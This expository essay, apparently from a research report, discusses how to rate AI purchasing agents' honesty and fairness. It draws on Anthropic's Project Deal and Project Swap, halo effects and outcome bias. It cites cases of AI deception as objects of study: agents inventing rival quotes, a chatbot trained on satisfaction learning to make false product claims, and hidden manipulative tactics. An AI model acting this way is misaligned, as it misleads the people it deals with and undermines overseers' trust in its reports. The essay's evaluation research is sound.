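An observer has nothing to gain from either side, and researchers can provide the transcript, the instructions, both sides' limits and a log of what the agent looked up. If the agent claimed to have a rival quote for $58 but neither the log nor the company's files contain one, the observer can be fairly sure the agent invented it. Neither the seller nor a busy manager is likely to find this out. Observers can also reread a passage or compare 20 agents that faced the same seller, as did the coders who labelled job negotiations turn by turn for Urmi and Baten.

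However, observers have no stake in the outcome. They may barely notice a two-day silence in a transcript, while a seller who must empty a warehouse by Friday may consider it the most hostile thing the agent did. Observers may also not know what is normal in the trade, such as whether an opening offer at half the list price is insulting or routine. Those who are paid per transcript also have an incentive to skim.

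Even a complete file ends when the negotiation does, so it can't show whether the company kept to the deal unless researchers add the delivery and payment records. It also doesn't establish what the agent was trying to do. If the log shows that an agent asked for five further discounts after the company had chosen another supplier, an observer will reasonably call that bad faith. Without a record of that choice, the same requests could just be persistent bargaining.

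### Project Deal in detail

Project Deal is useful here because people judged what agents had done with things they owned, and the weaker agents were assigned at random. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's messaging system without human involvement.

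Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs everyone had Opus, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people handed over the goods afterwards. That run produced 186 deals from more than 500 listings, worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants could watch two of the runs, but they answered a survey about all four before learning which one was real and how the runs differed.

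The evidence that Haiku cost people money is fairly good. Opus had an average advantage of about $2.50 per item, both as a seller and as a buyer. Opus also got $3.64 more for the 44 items that it sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other. For example, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold it for $35. Opus sold a folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it for $38, with the same buyer and seller. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. The price estimates cover only items that sold, so they may overstate how well Opus haggled if it was better at finding keen buyers.

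The survey showed almost none of this. Average fairness ratings were nearly identical for the two models, and satisfaction with individual deals was only 0.22 points higher with Opus on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales that their agents had put together. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. Anthropic's conclusion that the losing side didn't notice may well be right, but the fairness averages are poor evidence for it, since both ends of that scale meant unfair. If people rated ten deals, giving a 2 to five that they thought cheated the buyer and a 6 to five that they thought cheated the seller, the average would be 4, the same as for ten deals that everyone considered perfectly fair. Something like this could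 have happened in the mixed markets, where Haiku agents both bought and sold. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer, deals where Haiku overpaid would lower its average, and deals where it sold too cheaply would raise it again.

If 1 stood for unfair to the participant, Haiku's losses as a buyer and as a seller would at least push the average the same way. But the ratings of a person who felt cheated on the bike and lucky with the ruby would still average 4. An easy fix is to measure how far each rating lies from 4. The ten lopsided deals then score 2 on average and the ten fair ones 0. Researchers who also want to know who lost out can ask separately whether the deal was unfair to the buyer and to the seller.

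It's also unclear how participants could have recognised a bad price. They saw their results from all four runs, so the ruby's owner could compare $65 with $35. But only 161 items sold more than once, and for the rest people had only their own sense of what the item was worth. They didn't know the going rate or what the other side would have accepted. Anthropic had asked about prices in the interviews, including sellers' minimums, so it could have shown participants at least some of this information.

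The losses were also small and spread over unrelated objects. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average participant took part in about five, so having Haiku would have cost them roughly $14 in all. The rankings reflected both the money and the objects themselves. Someone might sensibly prefer the Haiku bundle because it included a book they wanted, even if they paid $3 too much for it.

The sample is also very small. Seventeen of 28 people is 61 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 42 to 76 per cent. Even if 70 per cent of all people would prefer what Opus got them, a sample of this size would fail to show a statistically significant difference about half the time. The rankings are consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, but about equally consistent with a sizeable preference for Opus.

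Every participant in Project Deal was the principal of one agent and the counterpart of all the others, and judged deals from both positions at once. At most, the project gives reason to doubt that principals can detect a modest price disadvantage from the deal alone. It doesn't show whether they could recognise a lie or a broken promise if they saw the conversation.

### Scoring agents against people's own rankings

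Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, relied less on what people notice. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and swapped the books on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books by interest, so that Anthropic could score the agents against those rankings.

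Ten books make 45 pairs, and an agent matched its person on a pair if both ranked the same book higher. The agents matched their people on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of the 45, where guessing would match 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the participants, and that they traded well given what they knew.

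This method improves on Project Deal because each person only has to say which books they want, which they know better than anyone else. They don't have to guess what another agent could have got for them, and an agent can't raise its score by being charming. The same method would work for the company's 40 purchasing agents. Managers could rank possible deals, such as $70 with delivery in a week and $62 with delivery in a month, and researchers could then check how high each agent's deal ranked.

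Such a score measures service to the principal, and may even fall when an agent cooperates. According to 凤凰网, some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their lists so that every participant would get one. A score based only on their own participants' rankings would treat that as failure, while giving the highest score to an agent that lied to everyone and got the favourite book. A low score may also result from a thin interview rather than poor bargaining. Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which helps separate these causes. It found that the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did.

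### What to show each rater

The table sets out which questions each rater can answer and what they would need to see first.

| Question | Principal | Counterpart | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent follow its instructions? | With the transcript | No | With the transcript and instructions |
| Did it answer questions and respond to offers? | With the transcript | Yes, if they negotiated in person | With the transcript |
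| Was the rival quote real? | With the company's records | Rarely | With the records and the agent's log |
| Did the deal meet this person's needs? | Yes, for the company | Yes, for the seller | Hardly |
| How did the two sides split the gain? | With the seller's limit | With the company's limit | With both limits |
| Did the company keep to the deal? | With payment records | Yes, after delivery | With later records |

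The full transcript would help principals most, because without it they see only the price and not how the agent got it. Reading three randomly chosen negotiations per agent would be manageable, and principals would no longer have to rely solely on the agent's own summary. A sample that small could miss a rare lie, so it is still worth having observers fill in a checklist for every transcript. Sellers represented by agents need the transcript just as much.

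Showing raters the instructions lets them separate what the agent chose to do from what the company ordered. Suppose one agent refuses to pay more than $62 because the company set that limit, and another refuses because it guesses, correctly, that the seller is desperate. Raters need to see the instructions to tell the two refusals apart and hold the company responsible for the first. Showing the instructions matters less if all 40 agents work under the same ones, which is the simpler arrangement for comparing agents.

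The limits, which economists call reservation prices, allow a rater to calculate the split:

seller's share = (price − seller's minimum) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

At $62 this is 2 ÷ 40, or 5 per cent, and at $80 it is 50 per cent. A rater needs to know both sides' limits to answer the question about the split. But a seller who learns that the company would have paid $100 may well mark the agent down for honesty too, although it told no lies. It is safer to have the seller answer the questions about honesty and procedure first, then see the company's limit, and then answer only the question about terms.

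Companies will be reluctant to reveal their limits to sellers, who could use them when negotiating the next order, so in live trading it makes more sense to show the limits only to observers. People may also misreport their limits. A seller whose real minimum is $60 has a reason to claim $75 if they suspect someone will use the figure to judge the split, because a price of $80 would then look much less generous than it was. In an experiment, researchers can avoid both problems by assigning the limits themselves and paying participants according to them. Everyone can then see the true figures after answering the first set of questions.

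## Halo effects

A seller who has the transcript and both price limits may still be unable to judge an agent's honesty separately from its other qualities. By the time the questionnaire arrives, the seller already has an overall impression of the agent, and answers each question partly from that impression. Psychologists call this a halo effect. An agent that replied within minutes and got every date right may receive a 6 for honesty, although the seller had no way to check what it said. Similarly, one annoyance can lower every score.

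Edward Thorndike, the psychologist who named the effect in 1920, found it in military ratings. The 1920s manual *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the scores for intelligence correlated .51 with those for physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. Eight judges also rated the cadets' general ability as officers and their flying ability, and these two ratings correlated .67 on average. The correlation between intelligence and physique seems implausibly high, but the ratings alone don't show how closely the qualities were actually related.

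Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, avoided this problem by changing the general impression while trying to keep the traits the same. They recorded two seven-minute interviews with one Belgian college instructor, who spoke English with a strong accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion. In the other he was cold, allowed little discussion, and gave weekly quizzes because otherwise "you can't trust them to do the reading". Each of 118 students watched one version. Their liking for him, on an 8-point scale, averaged 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one.

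The students also rated his looks, mannerisms and accent from extremely irritating to extremely appealing. Most of those who saw the warm version found his looks appealing, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The pattern for mannerisms was similar. About half of those who saw the warm version liked his accent, while the overwhelming majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating.

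The instructor might have smiled more when he was being warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both recordings without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in each. This check couldn't rule out that he spoke more harshly in the cold version, so the result for his accent is less secure.

The students didn't know this had happened. Most of those asked said their liking for the instructor hadn't affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. So there is little point in asking sellers whether an agent's efficiency influenced their view of its honesty.

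The students were rating what they found appealing, which leaves more room for feeling than judging whether an agent went back on a price it had agreed to. But halo effects can also change judgments of finished work. Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students gave an essay higher marks when they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor.

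People can also form an impression of an agent before they deal with it. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students considered a lecturer a more effective teacher if they had been told he was warm than if they had been told he was cold. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) varied how researchers described a language model independently of its quality, and found that users' ratings reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. If a company introduces its purchasing agent as the most advanced on the market, people may also rate the agent as fairer.

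### True halo and halo error

Good qualities are sometimes correlated. A model that follows instructions closely may both get delivery dates right and keep its promises, in which case a seller who rates it highly on both is right. Solomonson and Lance (1997) call the actual correlation between traits "true halo" and the effect of a rater's general impression on specific ratings "halo error."

A small calculation shows how much halo error can add. Suppose that competence and fairness correlate .20 across agents, and that sellers rate both in the same way:

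rating = .6 × trait + .6 × general impression + error

Every rating, trait and impression has a variance of 1. The impression is independent of both traits (perhaps the seller was in a good mood that day), and the errors are unrelated to anything else. The trait and the impression then each account for .36 of a rating's variance, and error for the remaining .28. The two ratings share the impression completely and the traits only partly, so they correlate

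.6 × .6 × .20 + .6 × .6 × 1 = .072 + .36 = .43

This is more than twice the real correlation. Without the impression, and with error filling the gap, the ratings would correlate only .07.

But a correlation of .43 could also occur without halo error. If sellers' competence and fairness really correlated .60, and each rating were .85 × trait + error, the ratings would correlate .85 × .85 × .60, or .43. A researcher who has only the ratings cannot tell these cases apart.

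A low correlation doesn't rule out halo error either. If the weight on the impression were .3 instead of .6, the ratings would correlate .072 + .09 = .16. This is below the true .20, so the sellers would seem to have exaggerated the difference between the traits. Several studies reported such "negative halo". *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed two of them and found support for the explanation that inaccurate ratings conceal an ordinary halo error.

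Ratings also don't closely follow changes in true halo. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* had people rate sets of videotapes in which the real correlations between qualities varied widely. Only extreme differences between the sets produced reliable differences in the correlations between ratings. Similarly, in the formula above, raising the true correlation from .20 to .60 raises the observed one only from .43 to .58.

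By the early 1990s, researchers had spent decades treating correlations between ratings of different qualities as a sign of poor rating. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, pointed out that these researchers had never agreed on a definition of halo. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because nobody had separated the true correlation between qualities from rater error.

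Halo effects are still hard to separate from real differences in ability, even with more elaborate statistics. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models with trained people as markers of school essays. The human markers' scores for different qualities of an essay correlated between .54 and .74, but most of this reflected real differences in ability. After a statistical model had allowed for those differences, the remaining correlation in the same human scores was between .00 and .26 when the model was fitted to those scores alone, and between .36 and .59 when it was fitted to human and AI scores together.

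### How capability can pass for cooperation

In the calculation, the impression was unrelated to the agent. An impression that depends on the agent's competence is a bigger problem for a validation study, because the test being validated may also measure competence.

Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, compared three explanations of halo error: a general impression influences every rating, a single striking trait influences every rating, or raters fail to distinguish the traits. The first explanation was best supported, and Solomonson and Lance later found that the general impression affected all traits about equally, regardless of how strongly the traits were actually related. If so, a seller impressed by an agent's competence will also rate its honesty more highly.

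Suppose that competent purchasing agents are no fairer than the rest, but that sellers' impressions correlate .7 with competence and not at all with fairness. A cooperation test that requires long calculations correlates .8 with competence and, again, not at all with fairness. If competence is the only thing connecting the test to the impression, its correlation with the fairness ratings is

.6 × .7 × .8 = .34

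A test that measures cooperation, and correlates .5 with fairness but not with competence, would correlate .6 × .5 = .30 with the ratings, so the company would choose the wrong test.

Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the halo problem. If each seller's impression of an agent were independent of the others', averaging ten sellers per agent would lower the correlation between the competence and fairness ratings in the first example from .43 to .25, close to the true .20. If all ten sellers shared the same impression, averaging would remove only the error and raise the correlation to .58. Sellers who have all seen an agent get its dates right probably share much of their impression.

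### Experiments with robots and AI agents

The .7 in that example is invented. Recent studies give mixed evidence on whether competence changes how people see a machine's intentions. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), users who considered an AI assistant more intelligent trusted its ability more (a standardised coefficient of .65), but also its integrity (.49) and its benevolence (.36). The association is weaker for traits less related to intelligence, as one would expect if perceived intelligence influenced the other ratings. But the study didn't vary the assistant's intelligence, so true halo could produce the same figures. The same limitation applies to the strong correlation that Attig and colleagues found between cooperativity and competence.

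Experiments give less support for the idea. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe their earlier study, in which a robot's competence raised people's trust in its abilities but not their sense that it cared about them. In their new experiment, 80 students searched a field for coded cubes, taking turns with a robotic dog controlled by a hidden researcher. The dog either found useful cubes or made mistakes. It also either followed the student and did a "happy dance" at each success, or kept its distance. Students trusted the abilities of an attentive dog that searched badly about as much as those of a competent one, so the halo effect ran from apparent goodwill to perceived ability. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that a robot's errors mainly lowered its ratings for capability and reliability, and had less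 effect on people's impressions of it as a partner.

Misconduct can also lower ratings of ability. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), some people saw an interface that exposed a language model's manipulative tactics while they were talking to it. They rated the model .85 standard deviations less ethical and .52 standard deviations less capable than a control group did. Part of the drop in rated capability may be reasonable, since biased advice is worse. But the warned group still rated the advice lower after the researchers had told both groups about the model's hidden incentive. An early bad impression may therefore outlast the difference in information that caused it, although the warned group had also spent longer thinking about the manipulation.

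Ratings of different traits don't always move together, as they would if a general impression affected them all equally. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) had a robot tease people by handing an object over deceptively. People rated this robot less ethical and less benevolent than one that handed the object over normally, but slightly more competent, perhaps because the trick took skill. In another experiment, *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate*, a humanlike cue raised an AI's rated warmth by .30 of a standard deviation but did not change its rated competence.

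Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, studied a setting closer to that of the purchasing agents. Their 290 participants either negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager or dealt with an agent that had a motive to conceal something, such as a sales agent trying to sell them more than they needed. The agent, based on GPT-4o from 2024, was set high on five traits, including warmth, expertise and transparency, or had one of the five lowered. Transparency, which meant letting people see some of the agent's reasoning, mattered most to how the interactions went. The evidence about expertise is weak because participants were split across five scenarios and several versions of the agent, with roughly a dozen people for each combination.

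Some apparent halo error may arise because people count mistakes as bad behaviour. When *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) asked people what an AI does wrong, 14 interviewees mentioned inaccuracies, a theme that included plain errors, hallucinations (invented facts) and deepfakes. A seller who lowers an agent's fairness rating because it muddled the delivery dates may see that mistake as a way of treating people badly. This is as damaging to a validation study as halo error, because the fairness rating still depends on competence.

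### Varying one trait at a time

The company can measure this dependence with an experiment. It scripts two versions of a purchasing agent that make the same offers, give the same truthful answers and keep the same promises. One version also makes slips, such as adding up an order wrongly and correcting the total in its next message. The company randomly assigns sellers to the versions and asks them to rate how honest and fair the agent was. Since the agent's conduct is otherwise the same, any difference in the ratings comes from the slips.

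The slips must not harm the seller, or a lower fairness rating could be deserved. Scripting the slips is safer than telling a language model to be less expert, because a model with that instruction might also concede more or explain itself less. As a check similar to Nisbett and Wilson's silent film, coders can compare the versions using only the offers and promises, with the slips removed. They should find no difference.

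Researchers can also use the result to estimate how much of a validity coefficient comes from the halo effect. In the earlier example, one standard deviation of competence raises fairness ratings by .6 × .7 = .42 of a standard deviation. Multiplying this by the test's correlation with competence, .8, gives the .34 correlation with fairness ratings that the test showed without measuring fairness at all. This calculation requires expressing the competence gap between the two scripted versions in standard deviations of actual competence among the company's 40 agents.

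The company would need about 90 sellers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of .42, and nearly 400 per version for a shift of .20. It should also vary honesty, for example by having half the agents in each group invent a rival quote that the sellers later learn about. McKee and colleagues similarly varied how considerate and how skilled their game-playing agents were. If the invented quote barely lowers the ratings, the ratings are a poor criterion even without any halo error.

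### Remedies

If different sellers rate different traits, one person's mood can't affect both ratings. In the first example, the correlation would fall from .43 to .07. But the sellers who rate fairness have still seen how competent the agent is, so the capability test would keep its correlation of .34 with their ratings. Hiding the evidence of competence from the people who rate fairness would help more. Observers could receive only the agent's factual claims and promises, and the records needed to check them.

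Asking raters about specific incidents may also reduce halo error. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn that people who evaluate language models confuse fluent writing with true statements, and similarly recommend splitting a text into single facts for raters to check one by one. This is a position paper, and it doesn't test whether splitting reduces halo error. There is still good reason to expect specific questions to help, because a rater who is asked whether the agent confirmed the $62 it had accepted has less freedom to answer from a general impression. But a seller who dislikes the agent may still be quicker to remember an incident, or to call a change of mind a broken promise.

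Training raters is less promising, at least if it consists of a warning. *Procedures in employment psychology* told raters to free each rating from their general impression, but said elsewhere that the average rater wouldn't manage this without help from the scale itself. Nisbett and Wilson's findings support this, since their students mostly denied any such influence even when asked about it directly. Training people to spread their scores could also make them invent differences between traits that really do go together. Observers with a pile of transcripts could easily try the manual's suggestion to rate everyone on one ability before starting on the next, but a seller who has met only one agent can't use it.

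The company can't simply drop the sellers most prone to halo error, either. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that a rater's halo error on one occasion only weakly predicted their halo error on the next when the behaviour being rated had changed, with an average correlation of about .20.

Another proposal was to correct the ratings afterwards by removing the part of each one that the rater's overall evaluation predicts. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* argues that this inevitably removes some real differences as well. For example, an agent that lies deserves a low overall evaluation, so the correction would restore some of the points it lost on honesty.

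It is better to control for competence, using a measure that doesn't come from the sellers, such as the agents' error rate on routine orders. In the example, this lowers the capability test's correlation with the fairness ratings from .34 to zero and raises the real cooperation test's correlation slightly, from .30 to .33. An imperfect measure of competence would leave some of the contamination. If competent agents really are fairer, the correction will also remove some of the valid correlation between a good cooperation test and the ratings.

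## Ratings changed by knowing the result

Outcome bias means judging a decision, or whoever made it, by a result that should not change the judgment. Suppose two sellers, a few months apart, each sell office chairs to the same purchasing agent at $62 a chair after almost identical negotiations. The market price rises to $80 a week after the first deal and falls to $50 a week after the second. The first seller may feel cheated and the second lucky, although the agent treated them alike and could not have foreseen either change. If the first seller then gives the agent a lower mark for honesty, the rating shows outcome bias.

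### The surgery experiment and its successors

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the stated risk was 8 per cent both times. Across seven such pairs of cases, they rated decisions that turned out well 0.70 higher on average. The true effect may be larger, because each student judged both versions and many remembered and repeated their first answer.

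Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should take the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored it, but all four had rated the successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description said, or had operated badly. A later experiment therefore stated that the physician had no further information and did not personally perform the operation. The gap shrank to 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. In another experiment, a fair roulette wheel determined whether a gamble won. A man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings also changed with the result of a gamble he hadn't taken. A man who took the $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.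 Similarly, a seller could rate a purchasing agent lower after learning that another buyer would have paid more.

The last experiment measured whether people would trust the decision maker again. 111 students imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards for them both, where a red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the make-up of the other. In one version, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched. Switching made more sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck held few red ones, than after a red card. But when the student won both times, 13 people became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less willing, although the losing student had made the better choice.

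Twenty students are a small sample, but larger studies have found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people, each of whom judged only one version. They again found that results affected ratings of the decision.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Twin-2K-500*) included the bypass case in a survey of 2,058 Americans, each of whom read only one version. Ratings of the decision averaged 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, a gap of about 0.6 of a standard deviation. When the same people read the same versions again about a month later, their ratings averaged 1.64 and 1.04.

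The two versions also differed in the stated risk, which was 8 per cent when the operation succeeded and 2 per cent when the patient died. The decision that ended in death was therefore safer, and people should have rated it higher, so the gap of 0.78 probably understates the effect of the result. However, a death is more surprising when the risk is 2 per cent, and some readers may have taken it as a sign that the physician had overlooked something.

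### An AI manager's random awards

The people in these studies had nothing to gain from the decisions they judged, whereas a seller gains or loses from the agent's decisions. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) tested people with something at stake. Participants worked together online to identify a robber in a visual puzzle. They believed an AI manager would then evaluate their play and give the best player a £0.50 bonus, but the researchers chose the winners at random.

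Winners rated the manager as fairer, more trustworthy, more competent and a better leader than losers did. The 1,157 participants in the first experiment got a description of the manager in words, while the 1,348 in the second saw a face. The gap in fairness ratings was roughly half a standard deviation in both experiments. In the first, winning or losing affected ratings far more than whether the description called the manager a strong or weak problem-solver.

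A player who had clearly done well but lost had some reason to doubt the manager's judgment. However, good players were as likely to lose as poor ones, so the average gap can't come from anything the manager did. Sellers' ratings may likewise be understandable but still a poor guide to how the agent behaved.

### The robot with scripted advice

In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) looked for the same effect in results that people had partly caused themselves. They reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people searched a series of possibly dangerous places with a simulated robot. The robot went in first and advised whether to put on protective gear. The gear always worked, and entering a dangerous place without it always killed the player's character. Putting it on took time, so wearing it everywhere was not the best strategy.

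The robot's sensor readings and advice followed a fixed script, so two people with the same version of the robot could get different results only by making different choices. In Study 1, people completed three missions of eight places each. Some had a robot that was always right, and others had one with a faulty camera that was right 80 per cent of the time. The robots also differed in how much they explained. In Study 2, people searched 45 places with one of three robots. One explained nothing, one explained its decisions, and one explained both its decisions and what it had learned from mistakes.

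Afterwards, people rated the robot from 1 to 7 on statements about its ability, its benevolence (for example, whether it was concerned about their welfare) and its integrity (for example, whether sound principles guided its behaviour). Gurney and colleagues then fitted this equation:

rating = constant + β₁ × share of correct choices + β₂ × share of advice followed + version of the robot + error

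The table gives β₁, the predicted change in the rating if a person went from getting every choice wrong to getting every choice right, with its standard error in brackets.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 (159 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.12 (1.45), 78 people | 3.03 (1.38) |
| Benevolence | 3.02 (1.26), 199 people | 4.52 (1.64) |
| Integrity | 1.91 (0.89), 199 people | −0.71 (1.61) |

The benevolence result is the most consistent. In Study 1, benevolence ratings were about 0.13 points higher for each additional correct choice, so a person who got four more of the 24 choices right would rate the robot's benevolence about half a point higher. In Study 2, the increase was about 0.10 points per correct choice. The integrity result appears only in Study 1. It also rests on three statements, because the researchers had dropped others, including those on justice and fairness, as irrelevant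 to the task.

The evidence on ability is weak. Only 78 people in Study 1 completed the ability questions, too few to reveal much. In Study 2 the coefficient was statistically significant, but adding people's choices to the equation did not clearly improve its fit (p = .08).

Gurney and colleagues' findings are also correlational. People who chose better may have paid more attention or understood the robot's explanations better, and either could have made them like it more. In Study 2, with the share of correct choices held constant, people who followed more of the robot's advice rated it as less benevolent (a coefficient of −5.21). The share of advice followed and the share of correct choices overlap, so either coefficient is hard to interpret alone. People who followed a wrong recommendation to go in unprotected lost their character because of the robot's mistake, so they had more reason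 to complain than people who ignored it. Han and colleagues' experiments avoid these problems because chance decided who won.

### When a result is evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can still be a reasonable ground for suspicion when the decision maker knew something that the judge doesn't, especially if the decision maker has a reason to deceive. Their surgery cases ruled this out by giving readers all the relevant information. They criticise an earlier experiment by Mitchell and Kalb for not ruling it out. Nurses in that experiment read about a colleague who had left a bed rail down, and held the colleague more responsible if the patient fell out. But a fall could suggest that the patient had been sleeping badly, which the colleague might have noticed.

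Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging by results is justified, and criticised other researchers for not showing that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that this criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring a particular cause from an effect that could have had others. Lipshitz added that researchers could study how people judge by results without settling whether doing so is a bias.

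An effect can make a cause more probable without proving it. Suppose agents invent a rival quote in 10 of every 100 negotiations. The seller gets a poor price in 8 of those 10, and in 36 of the 90 honest negotiations. Of the 44 sellers with a poor price, 8 faced an invented quote, so a poor price should raise a seller's estimate of the chance of a lie from 10 to 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, since the other 36 dealt with an honest agent. Once the seller has checked the quote against the company's records, the price should no longer affect the honesty rating.

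The best evidence that knowing the result can improve ratings comes from a study of a shopping chatbot. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. They rewarded one for satisfaction at the end of the conversation and the other for satisfaction after a simulated purchase had shown whether the product was suitable. In their tests, the first kind of training taught chatbots to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. Two hundred people then used one version or the other to shop for a product with a required feature. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether their product had the feature.

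Before buyers knew the result, they rated the two versions almost the same, 3.74 for the first and 3.69 for the second. Afterwards, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. Buyers regretted 64 per cent of their decisions with the first version and 23 per cent with the second. A company that collected ratings only at the end of the conversation would have missed this difference. It is unclear how much of the drop was due to being misled and how much to ending up with the wrong product, since the two usually happened together.

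A seller can reasonably use the result to judge conduct it doesn't yet know about. But if the seller already knows that the agent invented a quote and has marked the agent down for it, marking its honesty down further because the price was poor counts the result twice. The agent would have been just as dishonest if the quote had failed to lower the price. A company also counts the result twice if it combines prices and fairness ratings into an overall score, because the ratings already partly reflect the prices.

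Outcome bias is a problem mainly for ratings of honesty, good faith and procedure. Some other questions are about the result itself. A question about fair terms is about the price, and late payment is direct evidence that the company didn't keep to the deal.

### A test that predicts only the price

Outcome bias can make a useless cooperation test look valid. For example, a test might use a game in which the cleverest move is selfish and hard to find. Weak models would never find it, so they would look cooperative. If the same models later overpaid when buying chairs, the sellers would rate them as fair because they got a good price. The test scores would then predict the ratings, but only because weak models do well on both.

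Suppose that the scores on this test are unrelated to conduct but correlate .40 with the result, meaning the price that sellers receive. Suppose too that

rating = .5 × conduct + .5 × result + error

where every quantity except the error has a variance of 1, and conduct, result and error are independent of one another. The validity coefficient is then

.5 × 0 + .5 × .40 = .20

A test that correlated .40 with conduct and not at all with the result would also correlate .20 with the sellers' ratings. The company could not distinguish the two tests using those ratings alone. With 40 agents, it would also have difficulty detecting either test's correlation with the ratings, since the 95 per cent confidence interval around .20 runs from about −.12 to .48.

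More ratings would make the useless test look better. If each agent's conduct and typical prices stay the same from seller to seller, averaging ten sellers' ratings of each agent removes most of the error and raises the coefficient from .20 to .27. Averaging reduces the effect of luck that differs between sellers, such as a change in the market price, but not the effect of an agent's habit of overpaying.

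Comparing sellers' ratings with the purchasing managers' ratings can help, because a high price pleases the seller and displeases the manager. Suppose managers give conduct and price the same weight as sellers do, except that a high price lowers their ratings. The useless test then correlates −.20 with their ratings, and the real one still correlates .20. If managers see only the deal, they can't judge conduct, so the real test would correlate about zero with their ratings, but the useless one would still correlate negatively. A test that correlates positively with sellers' ratings and negatively with managers' ratings may therefore be predicting who gets the money. But it could also be measuring generosity, which managers have reason to dislike, so this pattern doesn't prove that the test is useless.

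### Raters who know the test score

A test can also appear valid because raters know the scores, as with the supervisor who had seen an employee's top mark on a reasoning test. Suppose sellers know each purchasing agent's score on the cooperation test, and each additional standard deviation in that score raises their ratings by .3 of a standard deviation. Even scores assigned at random would then correlate .30 with the ratings, which is higher than the .20 correlation for the real scores when nobody knew them.

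A test result could affect sellers' ratings even if they never see the actual score. A company might advertise its best agents as certified cooperative, or sellers might recognise the underlying model and know its place in a public ranking. Han and colleagues' experiment with written descriptions suggests that even a little information can change ratings. Among players who did not win, those who had read a single sentence describing the manager as a confident problem-solver rated it about a fifth of a standard deviation fairer than those who had read a less flattering sentence. Winners' fairness ratings showed no such difference, although the effect of the description did not differ significantly between winners and losers.

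Using language models as raters doesn't clearly solve either problem. Toubia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini each participant's earlier survey answers and asked it to respond as that person. These simulated participants showed no significant outcome bias in the bypass case, but they all approved of the operation, so they may just have favoured doctors. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a known bias in AI judges, meaning that a judge may ignore errors in the reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct. A judge with this bias could overlook an invented quote in a negotiation that ended in a good deal.

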